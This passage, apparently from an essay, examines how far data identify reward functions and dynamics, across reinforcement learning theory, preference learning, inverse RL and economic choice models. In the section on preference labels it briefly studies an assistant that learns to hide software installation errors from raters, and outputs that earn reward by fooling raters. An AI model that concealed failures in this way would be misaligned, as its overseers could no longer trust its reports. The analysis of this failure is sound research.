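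Grimm and colleagues bound how much of the dynamics stays ambiguous when a model is tested on *m* policies and *k* value functions, none of which is a linear combination of the others. With *S* states, *A* actions and known rewards, at most *S*(*SA* − *mk*) free numbers remain in the dynamics. This bound reaches zero when *m* = *A* and *k* = *S*, and then only the true dynamics pass the test. With fewer policies or value functions, much more can remain open. For example, a world with 100 states and four actions has 39,600 free transition probabilities. Testing ten value functions under every action gives 4,000 equations, which can leave about nine-tenths of the dynamics undetermined.

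Grimm and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage because a model with limited capacity can ignore whatever does not affect the values, which *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes as aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. In the group's experiments on small navigation, catching and pole-balancing tasks, models fitted to the values led to better policies than models fitted to the transitions, especially when the models were small. They also interpret MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari games, as an application of this principle. The drawback is that such a model suits only the values it learned from. If the owner starts to care about the table, the model that sends the robot to the sofa or the shelf becomes useless.

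For the comparison with rewards, it matters that the learners in those experiments had the individual transitions, from which they computed the value updates. Their data would have determined the dynamics at every state and action they covered, but their training objective did not require them to learn those dynamics. An agent can thus end up with ambiguous dynamics despite complete data, because its designers train it on a coarser objective.

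### Hidden state

Most robots do not observe the whole state. Control engineers have long studied what a log of inputs and sensor readings reveals about a system whose inner state is hidden, and for linear systems the answer is exact. Let *u* be the input, *x* the hidden state and *y* the reading:

x_(t+1) = Ax_t + Bu_t

y_t = Cx_t + Du_t

Oymak and Ozay (2018), in *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory*, recall the standard result that, even without noise, inputs and readings determine the matrices A, B and C only up to a similarity transformation, which is a change of coordinates for the hidden state. For any invertible matrix *M*, replacing *x* with *Mx*, A with *MAM*⁻¹, B with *MB* and C with *CM*⁻¹ leaves every reading unchanged.

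Data on inputs and readings can't determine the units of a hidden quantity. Let *x* be the heat in the robot's motor, with *x*_(t+1) = 0.5*x*_t + 2*u*_t and a reading of 3*x*. One unit of input then produces readings of 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. If we measure the heat in units a tenth the size, every value of *x* is ten times larger, the input's coefficient becomes 20 and the reading's becomes 0.3, but the readings are the same. With two hidden quantities, such as the heat of the motor and the heat of the battery, the data also can't determine which is which, and two independent mixtures of them would fit equally well. In general, a system with *n* hidden quantities has *n*² free numbers. *A New Approach to Learning Linear Dynamical Systems* (2023) likewise recovers A, B and C only up to a similarity transformation.

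The log does determine the system's response to its inputs, given by the sequence D, CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, which engineers call the Markov parameters. Oymak and Ozay feed the system random inputs and in effect measure how strongly each reading correlates with the input one step earlier, two steps earlier and so on. For a stable system, a single long run is enough, and the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the run's length. Their setting excludes hidden quantities that no input can affect or that never influence a reading, and we could learn even less about those from the log.

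This closely resembles potential shaping. In both cases a family of functions fits the data perfectly, and more direct data (the hidden state, or the reward on each step) would single out one member. The ambiguity about the hidden state is also harmless for the model's usual purpose, because every member predicts the same readings for every sequence of inputs, including sequences the robot has never tried. It would matter to an engineer who wanted to write a penalty for overheating directly into the model, because they would have to find out which coordinate was the motor's heat.

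### Can preference labels hit back?

Yudkowsky wrote that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs but not at wrong goals. An obvious reply is that training can penalize a model for wrong preferences in the same way as for wrong predictions. Training corrects beliefs through a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the target, and developers can compute a loss from data on preferences just as well. If a model learns that lying is bad but misses the exceptions, examples of the exceptions will raise its loss and training will correct it.

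This reply is right about identifiability. Where preference data cover the relevant cases and are as direct as the transition data, they determine the function behind the labels as well as transition data determine the dynamics. Outside those cases, training corrects neither preferences nor beliefs, as with the robot trained only on wooden floors. The labels must be direct because preferences between whole episodes still leave the potentials undetermined.

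The usual objection is that the loss corrects the model towards whatever the labels reward, which may not be what people want. This is a serious worry, but it is separate from ambiguity, because the labels could fit exactly one reward function and that function could still be wrong. Yudkowsky also lists it separately, on MIRI's website. In point 18 of his list, he argues that no reward signal is reliable ground truth, because some outputs earn a high reward by fooling or replacing the people who give it. In point 20, he adds that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a perfect learner of their feedback learns an unfaithful description of their preferences.

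Random labeling errors differ from systematic ones because more data can make up for them, as long as fewer than half the labels are swapped. Suppose a rater prefers the better of two episodes 73% of the time. If 30% of the labels are then swapped at random, the better episode still wins 59% of the time, so the signal is weaker but points the same way. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on a public set of human choices between chatbot replies, with some labels swapped at random. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies fell by half when about 16% of the labels were swapped for a small model, and about 33% for a larger one.

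Systematic errors do not average out with more data. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can hide the error messages when an installation fails. Suppose a visible failure is worth −4, a hidden failure −5 because it is harder to repair, and an untouched system 0. A rater who sees a clean log can't tell an untouched system from a hidden failure. If the rater thinks an untouched system is 80% likely, they value the clean log at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1. With β = 1, the rater will then prefer the hidden failure to the visible one about 95% of the time. The paper proves that, when each state always looks the same to the rater, the standard method, given unlimited comparisons, learns the return as the rater perceives it, up to a constant. In this example, it therefore learns to favor hiding errors.

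Identifiability and label quality are no longer separate problems once the learner tries to correct for the raters. Suppose it knows that this rater gives a clean log an 80% chance of being innocent. It can then treat the −1 as a weighted average of two unknown returns instead of the value of a hidden failure. But that gives one equation in two unknowns, so correcting the bad label makes it ambiguous. Lang and colleagues show that the rest of the feedback removes the ambiguity in some environments, while in others enough remains to permit arbitrarily bad behaviour. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) likewise traces several failures of reward learning to the labels themselves, so no better fitting method can avoid them. Even a label as unpredictable as a coin toss can contain almost no information about what the rater would prefer on reflection.

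The learner is worse off if it does not know how the rater errs. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who chooses among slot machines and sometimes misperceives the result. If the user recognizes 90% of wins and mistakes 40% of losses for wins, two machines that pay out 20% and 60% of the time will seem to pay out 50% and 70% of the time. An unbiased user with the same initial beliefs and the same way of choosing, whose machines really pay out 50% and 70% of the time, makes choices with exactly the same probabilities. An observer who sees only the choices can never tell the two users apart.

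An observer who can interfere with the machines can sometimes tell a biased user from an unbiased one. Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of forced losses on one machine exposes a user with a strong enough confirmation bias, because that user explains the losses away and keeps playing when an unbiased user would leave. The test fails for a user who misses some wins but sees every loss correctly, because that user sees the forced losses just as an unbiased user does.

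Dynamics data can have systematic errors too. A wheel sensor might overstate every distance by a tenth, so that the robot learns the dynamics of its sensor readings instead of its true position. That is enough to predict further readings, and if the robot ever relies on true distances, it will bump into a wall that its camera can see, which exposes the error. With rewards, developers usually care about what a rater's button presses are supposed to indicate rather than the presses themselves, and the checks on that come mostly from the same people who press the buttons. This difference between rewards and dynamics is probably more important than the potentials, but it lies in what the labels measure, so it doesn't support the claim that rewards stay ambiguous when the labels are accurate. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* instead places the difference in what training favours,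 arguing that general ability lowers the training loss and alignment does not.

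## Proofs about behaviour: when the leftover ambiguity matters

An agent trained on returns can have the wrong reward for almost every step and still behave perfectly. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best. The proof uses Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. Q-values satisfy the equation

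Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in the next state. Now subtract Φ(*s*) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(*s*′) inside the bracket:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the bracket are the shaped reward, so this is the same equation for the shaped reward function, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The equation has only one solution, so shaping subtracts Φ(*s*) from the Q-value of every action in state *s*, and the best action stays the best. The same subtraction works for the Q-values of any fixed policy, so policies that were nearly optimal remain nearly optimal.

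Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change to the rewards apart from shaping and multiplying them all by a positive number can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm saw this happen in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it drove in circles around the starting point. Suppose that every step loses 1 point and a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. If the bonus comes from a potential, the step back also loses the 3 bonus points, and the round trip loses 2 points, as it would without the bonus.

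### A test for harmless ambiguity

Whether ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward function is for. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test: ambiguity is harmless for a use if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same result there. If *f*(*R*) is the data that a reward function *R* would produce and *g*(*R*) is the result of using it, the test requires that

f(R′) = f(R) implies g(R′) = g(R)

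Exact returns pass this test when used to find a best policy in the environment that produced them, because shaping doesn't change which policies are best. They fail it when used to tell the owner which step earned the points.

Some data fail to identify the best policy even when the agent stays in the same environment. Suppose a rater who never makes mistakes ranks three episodes, truly worth 5, 4 and 3, in the right order. One action always leads to the middle episode, and another leads to the best with probability 0.6 and to the worst with probability 0.4. The gamble is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, so the agent should take it. But values of 5, 4.5 and 3 fit the ranking equally well, and under those the agent should refuse the gamble. Noisy comparisons can avoid this problem by revealing the sizes of the differences. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most common kinds of reward data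 are good enough for finding a best policy, as long as the environment does not change.

### One changed transition

Now suppose someone moves a door in the A, B, C world, so that going left from A leads to C. The true reward for each action stays the same. Going left and then out now returns 1 + 2 = 3, while going right and then out still returns 2 + 2 = 4, so the agent should go right. Under the shaped rewards, left appears to return 4 + 3 = 7 and right 1 + 3 = 4, so an agent with those rewards goes left and gets a true reward of 3.

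This does not contradict the 1999 proof. The shaped reward of 4 for going left is the true reward of 1 plus B's potential of 3. In the changed world, potential shaping would use C's potential of −1 instead, so the reward for going left would be 0, the return would be 0 + 3 = 3, and the agent would choose correctly. But a learner that records one reward for each state and action has mixed the old destination's potential into the reward for the action, and it cannot separate the two using the returns. As Skalse and colleagues note, rewards for states and actions can absorb any potential in a deterministic world, because the action determines the next state. A learner that records a separate reward for each destination has no data on going left to C, so its inductive bias determines that reward.

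Only some of the reward functions that fit the old returns lead to the wrong choice. When rewards are recorded by state and action, going left in the changed world appears to return 3 + Φ(B) − Φ(C), while going right always appears to return 4. The agent therefore chooses wrongly if Φ(B) exceeds Φ(C) by more than 1.

| Rewards that fit the old returns | Φ(B) | Φ(C) | Left, then out | Right, then out | Choice |
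|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Right |
| Shaped rewards | 3 | −1 | 7 | 4 | Left |
| Least squares with a penalty on large values | 1.125 | 0.375 | 3.75 | 4 | Right |
| Same reward for every action in a state | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Tie |

All four reward functions recommend the same policy in the old world, which is to go left and then out. The penalty on large values happens to give the right answer after the change, although all five of its rewards are wrong. So the proofs show that a learner may fail in the changed world, but how often real learners fail depends on their inductive bias.

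### How free the learned reward is where the dynamics change

Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result, Theorem 4.2, for data that reveal only expected rewards. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner succeeds in climbing the hall rug 90% of the time, and the learner knows that an attempt earns 1 point on average. If a success earns *x* and a slip earns *y*, the learner knows only that 0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = 1. In a new flat with a thicker rug, the robot succeeds half the time, so an attempt earns 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* on average. With *x* = *y* = 1, this average is 1 point. With *x* = 2 and *y* = −8, which also fit the old data, it is −3 points. Other values that fit the old data can make the new average any number.

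The theorem covers any two sets of dynamics. However we assign a number to each state and action where the dynamics differ, some reward function fits the training data perfectly and has exactly those numbers as its expected rewards in the new environment. The proof solves two equations like the ones for the rug, one for each environment. They always have a solution, because two different probability distributions never give conflicting equations.

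This result holds only if the reward can vary with the next state and the data do not show how it varies. If the robot earns the same reward for an attempt whether or not it succeeds, then *x* and *y* must both be 1. Q-values do not show this variation, and neither does anything computed from them, including demonstrations of an optimal policy. Exact returns do, because the runs in which the robot slipped have their own returns.

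The theorem therefore does not apply directly to the A, B, C example, where the freedom comes from the potentials. Potentials can also give going left any apparent return, but they link the errors to one another. If rewards depend only on the state and action, returns leave at most one free number for each state, however many actions have new destinations, whereas Theorem 4.2 allows a separate free number for each changed action.

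### Correcting the agent without identifying its rewards

When the door moved, the agent's model of the dynamics became wrong too, since it still predicted that left led to B. One visit is enough to correct it. If the agent also learns the return from that visit, it finds that it earned 3 points, not the 7 its reward function predicted. The new return gives the equation 3 + Φ(B) − Φ(C) = 3, so Φ(B) and Φ(C) must be equal. Every reward function that fits both the old and the new returns now gives 3 for left and 4 for right, so the agent goes right.

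Its rewards may still be badly wrong. For example, setting the potentials of both B and C to 10 gives a reward of 11 for going left and −8 for leaving C, and these rewards fit all the returns. So a single return has corrected the agent's behaviour without identifying the reward function.

This mistake therefore lasts only if reward feedback stops at deployment while the agent can still see its transitions. Skalse and colleagues have such cases in mind, along with robots that learn in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from the real world's. As with the robot on its first carpet, the error then persists because supervision is unequal. In the opposite case, an agent that saw its returns but not its transitions would know that something was wrong, but not whether the error was in its rewards or its dynamics.

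Feedback at deployment does not correct every mistake, because an agent gets feedback only on what it tries. Suppose right changes to lead to B, as left already does. Going right and then out truly returns 2 + 4 = 6, the best available return. Under the shaped rewards, it appears to return 1 + 1 = 2, while going left and then out appears to return 5. The agent goes left, receives the 5 points it expected, and has no reason to change its behaviour. It never discovers that right leads to B, but it would still go left if it knew.

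*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar trap for agents that collect their own data. If an agent fits a reward model to its returns and then explores using only that model, it can stay where it learns nothing useful. In the worst case, no number of episodes is enough. The paper's algorithm instead chooses reward functions and values together, favouring combinations that fit the data and predict a high return. In the example, an agent with an accurate model of where going right leads would then try it, because some of the reward functions that fit the old returns assign it a very high reward.

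### What several environments reveal

Data from a second environment can remove ambiguity that would remain no matter how much data came from the first. Most proofs of this are about inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers a reward function from the behaviour of a demonstrator who already acts well. The learner sees neither rewards nor returns.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the demonstrator values variety as well as reward, so it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where λ measures how much it values variety. Unlimited demonstrations reveal these probabilities, and hence the differences between the Q-values in each state. They still leave one free number per state, much as returns do, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. The learner can't tell whether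 the demonstrator prefers an action for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to.

We can separate these motives by comparing two demonstrators with the same rewards but different discount factors. In the original A, B, C world without the crossing from B to C, going left earns 1 point now and 4 at the next step, while going right earns 2 now and 2 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, left is worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 and right is worth 2 + 1.8 = 3.8, so a demonstrator with λ = 1 goes left about 69% of the time. With γ = 0.5, both are worth 3, so the other demonstrator goes left half the time. The difference in value between left and right fell by 0.8 when γ fell by 0.4, so the later reward must be 2 points higher after left, and the immediate reward must then be 1 point lower.

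Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrators' behaviour under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, determines the reward function up to a constant added to every reward. Two sets of dynamics are sufficiently different when the only reward changes that preserve the demonstrators' behaviour in both environments are those that add a constant. In practice, if the two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated behaviour or dynamics can cause large errors in the rewards.

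Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a calculation on the transition probabilities and showed that it is both necessary and sufficient. When only the discount factor differs, the actions must differ enough in where they lead. Specifically, if each state is given a number and the numbers are not all equal, the choice of action in at least one state must change the expected number at the next step. The small example fails this test because only A offers a choice. The two demonstrators' behaviour therefore determines the difference between the rewards for left and right, but adding 5 to both would not change anyone's behaviour.

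Richer environments often satisfy the general condition. In Rolland and colleagues' experiments, it held in all 100 trials with random dynamics, 18 states and five actions. It also held in a 100-square grid where moves sometimes went astray, whether the demonstrators differed in how often this happened or in their discount factors.

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many demonstrators there are. If the robot earns a bonus on sunny days, its behaviour will not reveal this, because nothing it does affects the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that demonstrations can never identify the reward function when the state includes a variable the agent cannot influence. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent cannot influence that variable. It would matter if the bonus were really for a bright room and a later model of the robot could open the blinds.

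A learned reward function can therefore be good enough for a new environment without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when a demonstrator in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the rewards. They tested this in a grid where random wind pushed the agent around. Demonstrations from four agents that had faced different wind patterns were not enough to identify the rewards, but they were enough to train a best policy for other patterns. In the A, B, C world, by contrast, the first return after the door moved ruled out reward functions that had fitted all the earlier returns, so the earlier returns were not enough.

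Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further and let the learner design the environments. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the demonstrator always acts optimally. The learner first pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator either stay in one or switch to the other, which shows which it prefers. It can test all the pairs in one environment and then pair up the winners, so seven environments are enough to find the best of 100 states, and another seven find the worst. In every other state, the learner then offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. If the demonstrator is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 30%, the reward of its current state must be 30% of the way from the lowest reward to the highest. Each new environment can halve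 the range in which this probability could lie, so seven more are enough to find every reward to within 1% of the gap between the lowest and highest.

Twenty-one environments thus identify 100 rewards up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. The scale remains unknown because a demonstrator who always takes the best action doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. The learner also can't rule out that every state has the same reward, since any behaviour would then be optimal.

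Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also tested a learner that could only choose the walls of a 100-square maze. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points. Moving the walls helps because it changes the distances. If a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.8 prefers a square 4 steps away to a better one 11 steps away, the nearer square must be worth at least a fifth as much as the farther one.

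All these methods assume that the demonstrators share one reward function and act according to a known rule, and that the learner knows the dynamics or can estimate them. In this setting, the learner does know the dynamics before it infers the reward. But it sees the transitions directly and gets no reward labels, so this does not show an asymmetry under equal data.

### Outcome supervision and process supervision

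Researchers who train language models to reason distinguish between outcome supervision, which gives one label to a whole solution, and process supervision, which labels each step. Jia and colleagues' proof that totals are almost as good as per-step labels for learning from recordings concerns finding a good policy, and it assumes that the dynamics stay the same. Their method fits a reward function to the totals in half of the recordings. It then uses that function to fill in a reward for every step in the other half, and gives the result to any algorithm that needs per-step rewards. For any policy, the resulting error in its expected return is at most on the order of

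H^(3/2) × √(C log N / n)

where *H* is the episode length, *n* is the number of recordings and *N* is the number of candidate reward functions. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the policy visits any state and action more often than the recordings do.

*C* is measured per step rather than per episode, which can make it much smaller. Suppose an episode has 20 steps with two actions at each, the recorded actions were random, and earlier actions do not affect later states. A policy that always takes the first action takes it twice as often at each step as it appears in the recordings, so *C* is 2. But the policy produces its complete sequence of actions 2^20, or about a million, times as often as that sequence appears in the recordings. Earlier analyses of learning from totals typically depended on the larger number.

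This advantage largely disappears for a language model that chooses one token at a time. Jia and colleagues point out that the state is then the whole text so far, so covering the final state means covering the complete sequence. Bounds for per-step labels depend on coverage of states and actions, so they get worse too.

The changed door shows why the proof needs fixed dynamics. The old recordings include going left from A and leaving from C, so they cover every state and action that the agent meets in the new world. But the proof relies on reward errors before a state cancelling those after it. In the old world, the shaped reward for left was 3 too high and the next reward was 3 too low. In the new world, left leads to C, where the next reward is 1 too high, so the errors add up to 4.

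Process labels can contain the same mistake if they come from outcomes. Engineers often score a step by how much it improves the chance of success, which they estimate by completing the task many times from that point. Jia and colleagues study this score as the advantage function, the Q-value of an action minus the value of the state before it. They prove that the advantage function of any policy can replace the reward function without changing the best policy. This is potential shaping again, with the value of each state as the potential. Using Q-values alone as rewards can fail because they count later rewards repeatedly. In the original A, B, C world, Q-values would give the worst episode (left, across and out) as high a total as the best.

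Advantages, like other shaped rewards, depend on the dynamics used to compute them. Under the best policy for the original world, A, B and C have values of 5, 4 and 2. The advantage of going left is therefore 1 + 4 − 5 = 0, that of going right is 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, and that of leaving from C is 0. Once left leads to C instead of B, an agent that uses these advantages as reward labels still goes left, even though every step had a label. With the true rewards as labels, it would have gone right.

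Learning from totals can also take far more data when the agent has to explore. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best after on the order of *CdH*³/ε² episodes. Here *d* measures the complexity of the functions the agent must learn, and *C* is now small if one mixture of situations covers those that any policy under consideration would reach. The algorithm does not require rewards to have a simple form such as a weighted sum, but it does assume that the agent's set of candidate functions contains good approximations to the true rewards and values.

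But the paper also constructs a problem with known dynamics and only two steps per episode, in which the reward depends on *d* unknown numbers. An agent with per-step labels needs on the order of *d*²/ε² episodes, while one with only totals needs a number that grows exponentially with *d*. Label count can't explain this gap, because per-step labels only double it, and the dynamics can't either, because the agent knows them from the start.

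## Economic data: known transitions and unknown payoffs

Economists found this ambiguity in records of real decisions five years before Ng and colleagues published their work on potential shaping. Economists often want to predict how firms or households would respond to a policy that nobody has tried, such as a subsidy for opening a factory. One way is to fit a dynamic discrete choice model, which treats each firm as an agent that picks one of a few actions every year to maximize its discounted profits. For example, a bus company decides whether to replace an engine, and a farmer decides whether to plant crops. The records show each firm's state, its action and the next state, but usually not what the firm gained or lost from the action.

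The transition probabilities come from the frequencies observed in these records, but the payoffs, which are the rewards in these models, have to be inferred from the choices. John Rust proved in 1994 that choices do not in general determine the payoffs. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) worked out exactly how much the choices leave undetermined, and described the payoffs as "far from identified".

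### One free number per state

Two firms in the same state often act differently. Economists model this by adding to each action's payoff a random shock that the firm sees and they don't. They usually assume they know the distribution of these shocks and the discount factor. Under the most common distribution, firms choose by the same rule as the demonstrators Cao and colleagues studied, so their choice probabilities determine the differences between Q-values but not the immediate payoffs.

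With *A* actions and *X* states, there are *AX* payoffs to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so the records contain only (*A* − 1)*X* independent probabilities. That leaves *X* payoffs free, one for every state. Two actions and six states give twelve payoffs but only six independent probabilities.

A rearranged Bellman equation shows what the free numbers are. If the shocks have the usual distribution and average zero, then

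R(s, a) = ln P(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Here *R* is the payoff, *P*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that a firm in state *s* chooses action *a*, and *V* is the value of being in a state. The records supply the choice probabilities and the transitions behind the average E, but not *V*. An economist can choose any value of *V* for each state, and the formula gives payoffs under which firms would behave exactly as they did. Raising *V* in one state has the same effect on the payoffs as lowering that state's potential, so this is potential shaping again, although the data are choices instead of returns.

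### One firm with three sets of costs

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, use a simulated firm to show how much this can matter. Each period the firm decides whether to be in a market. Entering costs 9. A firm that stays earns 13.5 when demand is high, 6 when it is medium and about 0.2 when it is low, minus a fixed cost of 5.5. A firm that leaves sells its equipment for a scrap value of 10, and a firm that stays out gets nothing. The discount factor is 0.95.

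Suppose an economist knows the earnings, the transitions and every choice probability, but not the three costs. If the costs don't vary with demand and staying out pays nothing, the six free numbers reduce to one, the potential of being in the market. Data on costs and scrap values are rare, so economists usually remove this last free number by setting either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues tried each option.

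A zero scrap value corresponds to a potential of 10. Leaving the market then loses 10 points of potential, which cancels the true scrap value. Entering gains 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so its payoff rises from −9 to 0.5, and the entry cost becomes a small gain in the model. A zero fixed cost corresponds to a potential of −110, which makes the payoff −9 − 104.5 = −113.5 for entering and 120 for leaving.

| | True costs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
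|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for entering | −9 | 0.5 | −113.5 |
| Payoff for leaving | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Payoff for staying when demand is high | 8 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Gain from a fixed entry subsidy | 5.42 | 5.42 | 5.42 |
| Gain from a 10% entry subsidy | 5.42 | −0.29 | 88.26 |

All three sets of costs predict the same choices in every state, so more records from this market could not show which is right. The last two rows give the predicted change in the value of a firm outside the market when demand is high.

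The fixed subsidy adds 0.9 to the payoff for entering in all three models. The models still differ only by potential shaping after this change, so they make the same predictions about how firms will respond and how much firms will gain. For example, all three predict that the chance of entering when demand is low will rise from 73% to 80%.

The other subsidy pays 10% of the entry cost. The true entry cost is 9, so this subsidy is also 0.9 and the two policies are identical. But the model with no scrap value has an entry payoff of 0.5, which the policy multiplies by 0.9, turning the subsidy into a tax of 0.05. This model predicts slightly less entry and a loss for the firm. In the model with no fixed cost, the entry cost is 113.5, so the subsidy is 11.35. A firm can then exit for a scrap value of 120 and re-enter the next period for about 102, so it does this whenever demand isn't high. When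 demand is medium, this model predicts that a firm's chance of staying in the market falls from 81% to 0.4%, but it actually falls to 70%.

A percentage change to one payoff gives wrong predictions because it multiplies the potential in that payoff but not in the others, so the potentials no longer cancel. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that only a few changes to the payoffs are safe whatever the transitions are. An economist can add amounts fixed in advance, multiply every payoff by the same number, or add the same amount to every payoff. Copying the entry cost from a second, more profitable market isn't safe, because the estimate for that market contains a different potential. In the simulation, this change raises the firm's value by 19.8, but the two models predict increases of 6.7 and 482.9.

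### Changing the transitions

Two 2014 papers, one by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki and the other by Norets and Tang, proved that predictions are generally not identified when the transitions change. As with the moved door in the A, B, C world, this is because the inferred payoff for an action includes the potential of the state the action used to lead to.

Suppose a new licensing rule turns away half of the firms that pay to enter. In the model with no scrap value, 9.5 points of the payoff for entering are the discounted potential of being in the market. Only half of the paying firms now get into the market, so the payoff should include 4.75 points of potential, and the model overstates the appeal of entering by 4.75 points. The model with no fixed cost understates it by 52.25 points.

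Yet economists often predict the effects of changed transitions, and many of these predictions are sound if the other assumptions behind them hold. Kalouptsidi and colleagues changed the demand transitions in their simulation so that all three demand levels were equally likely each period. All three models then predicted the same behaviour, including an 87% chance that an outside firm enters. They agree because whether the firm is in the market next period still depends only on its own decision, so the potentials cancel as before.

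The agreement depends on a parametric assumption, which is that the payoffs follow a formula with a few unknown numbers. Here the formula combines earnings, whose response to demand can be learned from the data, with costs that don't vary with demand. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that under such a formula, economists can predict the effects of changes in conditions the firm doesn't control, such as demand. Economists still can't generally predict the effects of changes in where the firm's own actions lead, as with the licensing rule. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki simulated a change of the second kind in a similar model, and their predictions went in the wrong direction.

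If the costs vary with demand, even the first kind of prediction can fail. For example, if a firm's equipment sells for more in a boom, the potential of being in the market could differ between booms and slumps. Changing how often booms occur would then change the value of each action's potential. This worry is realistic, because Kalouptsidi's earlier study of shipping used prices for new ships and ships sold for demolition and found that scrap values vary dramatically with the state of the industry. The parametric assumption therefore restores identification by ruling out reward functions that fit the choices, and it may rule out the true one.

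### Farmland with and without prices

The same paper tests these ideas on annual land-use records from 515 US counties. Each year, the owner of a field either plants crops or leaves it for other uses, such as pasture or hay. The state includes market conditions, the quality of the land and the number of years since the field last grew crops. About 85% of cropland stays in crops the next year, while only 1.6% of fields out of crops for at least two years return to them. In the model, this persistence comes from the costs of switching, which the owners' choices don't fully determine.

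Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated the costs in two ways. The first followed a 2013 study by Scott and assumed that leaving a field out of crops has no switching cost, whatever the field's history. The second used the fields' sale prices. A field's price should reflect everything its owner expects to earn from it, so the prices stand in for *V* in the formula above, which then has no free numbers left.

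Using prices changed the estimated costs a great deal. Under the zero-cost assumption, planting an acre cost $722 on average if the field had grown crops the year before, and $2,584 if it had rested for a year. It would be strange if a year's rest made land so much harder to plant. With prices, the two estimates were $1,229 and $1,119, which fits the idea that rest restores the soil. The 95% interval for the $1,119 estimate runs from $284 to $4,020, so the order of the two is unreliable. But a joint test rejected the assumption that leaving land out of crops costs nothing.

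In both versions, a permanent 10% increase in crop returns would eventually increase cropland by a little under 6%. The versions agree because owners' responses to past changes in returns show how much they care about returns, so a 10% increase can be treated as adding a known amount to the payoff for planting.

The version of the model without prices predicts that a fertilizer tax would increase cropland by 32%, while the version with prices predicts a 16% decrease. Resting a field saves fertilizer, but the study had no direct measure of how much, so it represented the tax as an extra replanting cost equal to a tenth of the benefit of a year's rest. In the version without prices, rest appears to make planting more expensive, so this benefit is negative and the tax acts as a subsidy. Both versions can reproduce the owners' past choices, so someone with only the planting records could not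 have chosen between them.

Prices help only if one accepts the study's assumption that many similar buyers compete for each field, so that its price equals its value to the owner. This simplifies the land market, where a neighbour may pay extra for the field next door. The fields that were sold did at least look similar to other fields.

### Assumptions in place of prices

Most economists don't have resale prices, and researchers have recently studied what they can infer under weaker assumptions. One difficulty is that the choices don't determine the discount factor either. As Magnac and Thesmar note, if the payoffs can be anything, the records of a firm that plans ahead are equally consistent with a firm that ignores the future.

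*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) uses assumptions about the shape of the payoff function. One such assumption might be that a farmer's payoff from a crop never falls when the crop becomes more profitable. Each assumption rules out the discount factors that would fit the observed choices only with payoffs of the wrong shape. With enough of these assumptions, one can identify both the discount factor and the payoffs without setting any action's payoff to zero.

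In an application to crop choices in one Iowa county, a single assumption narrows the yearly discount factor to between 0.681 and 0.848 for farmers who plant corn after corn about 40% of the time. Most studies assume 0.9 to 0.99, so these farmers seem less patient than the usual models allow. Each discount factor within the narrower range still goes with different payoffs.

Assumptions can identify a quantity in principle without making it easy to estimate. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020; posted in 2025) studies people who give extra weight to the present. Such a person has two discount factors, an ordinary one and another that lowers the weight of everything after today. Assuming that certain payoffs are equal in different situations usually narrows these down to a few possible pairs. But the two factors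 affect choices in almost the same way, so realistic amounts of data give a good estimate of their product but poor estimates of each factor.

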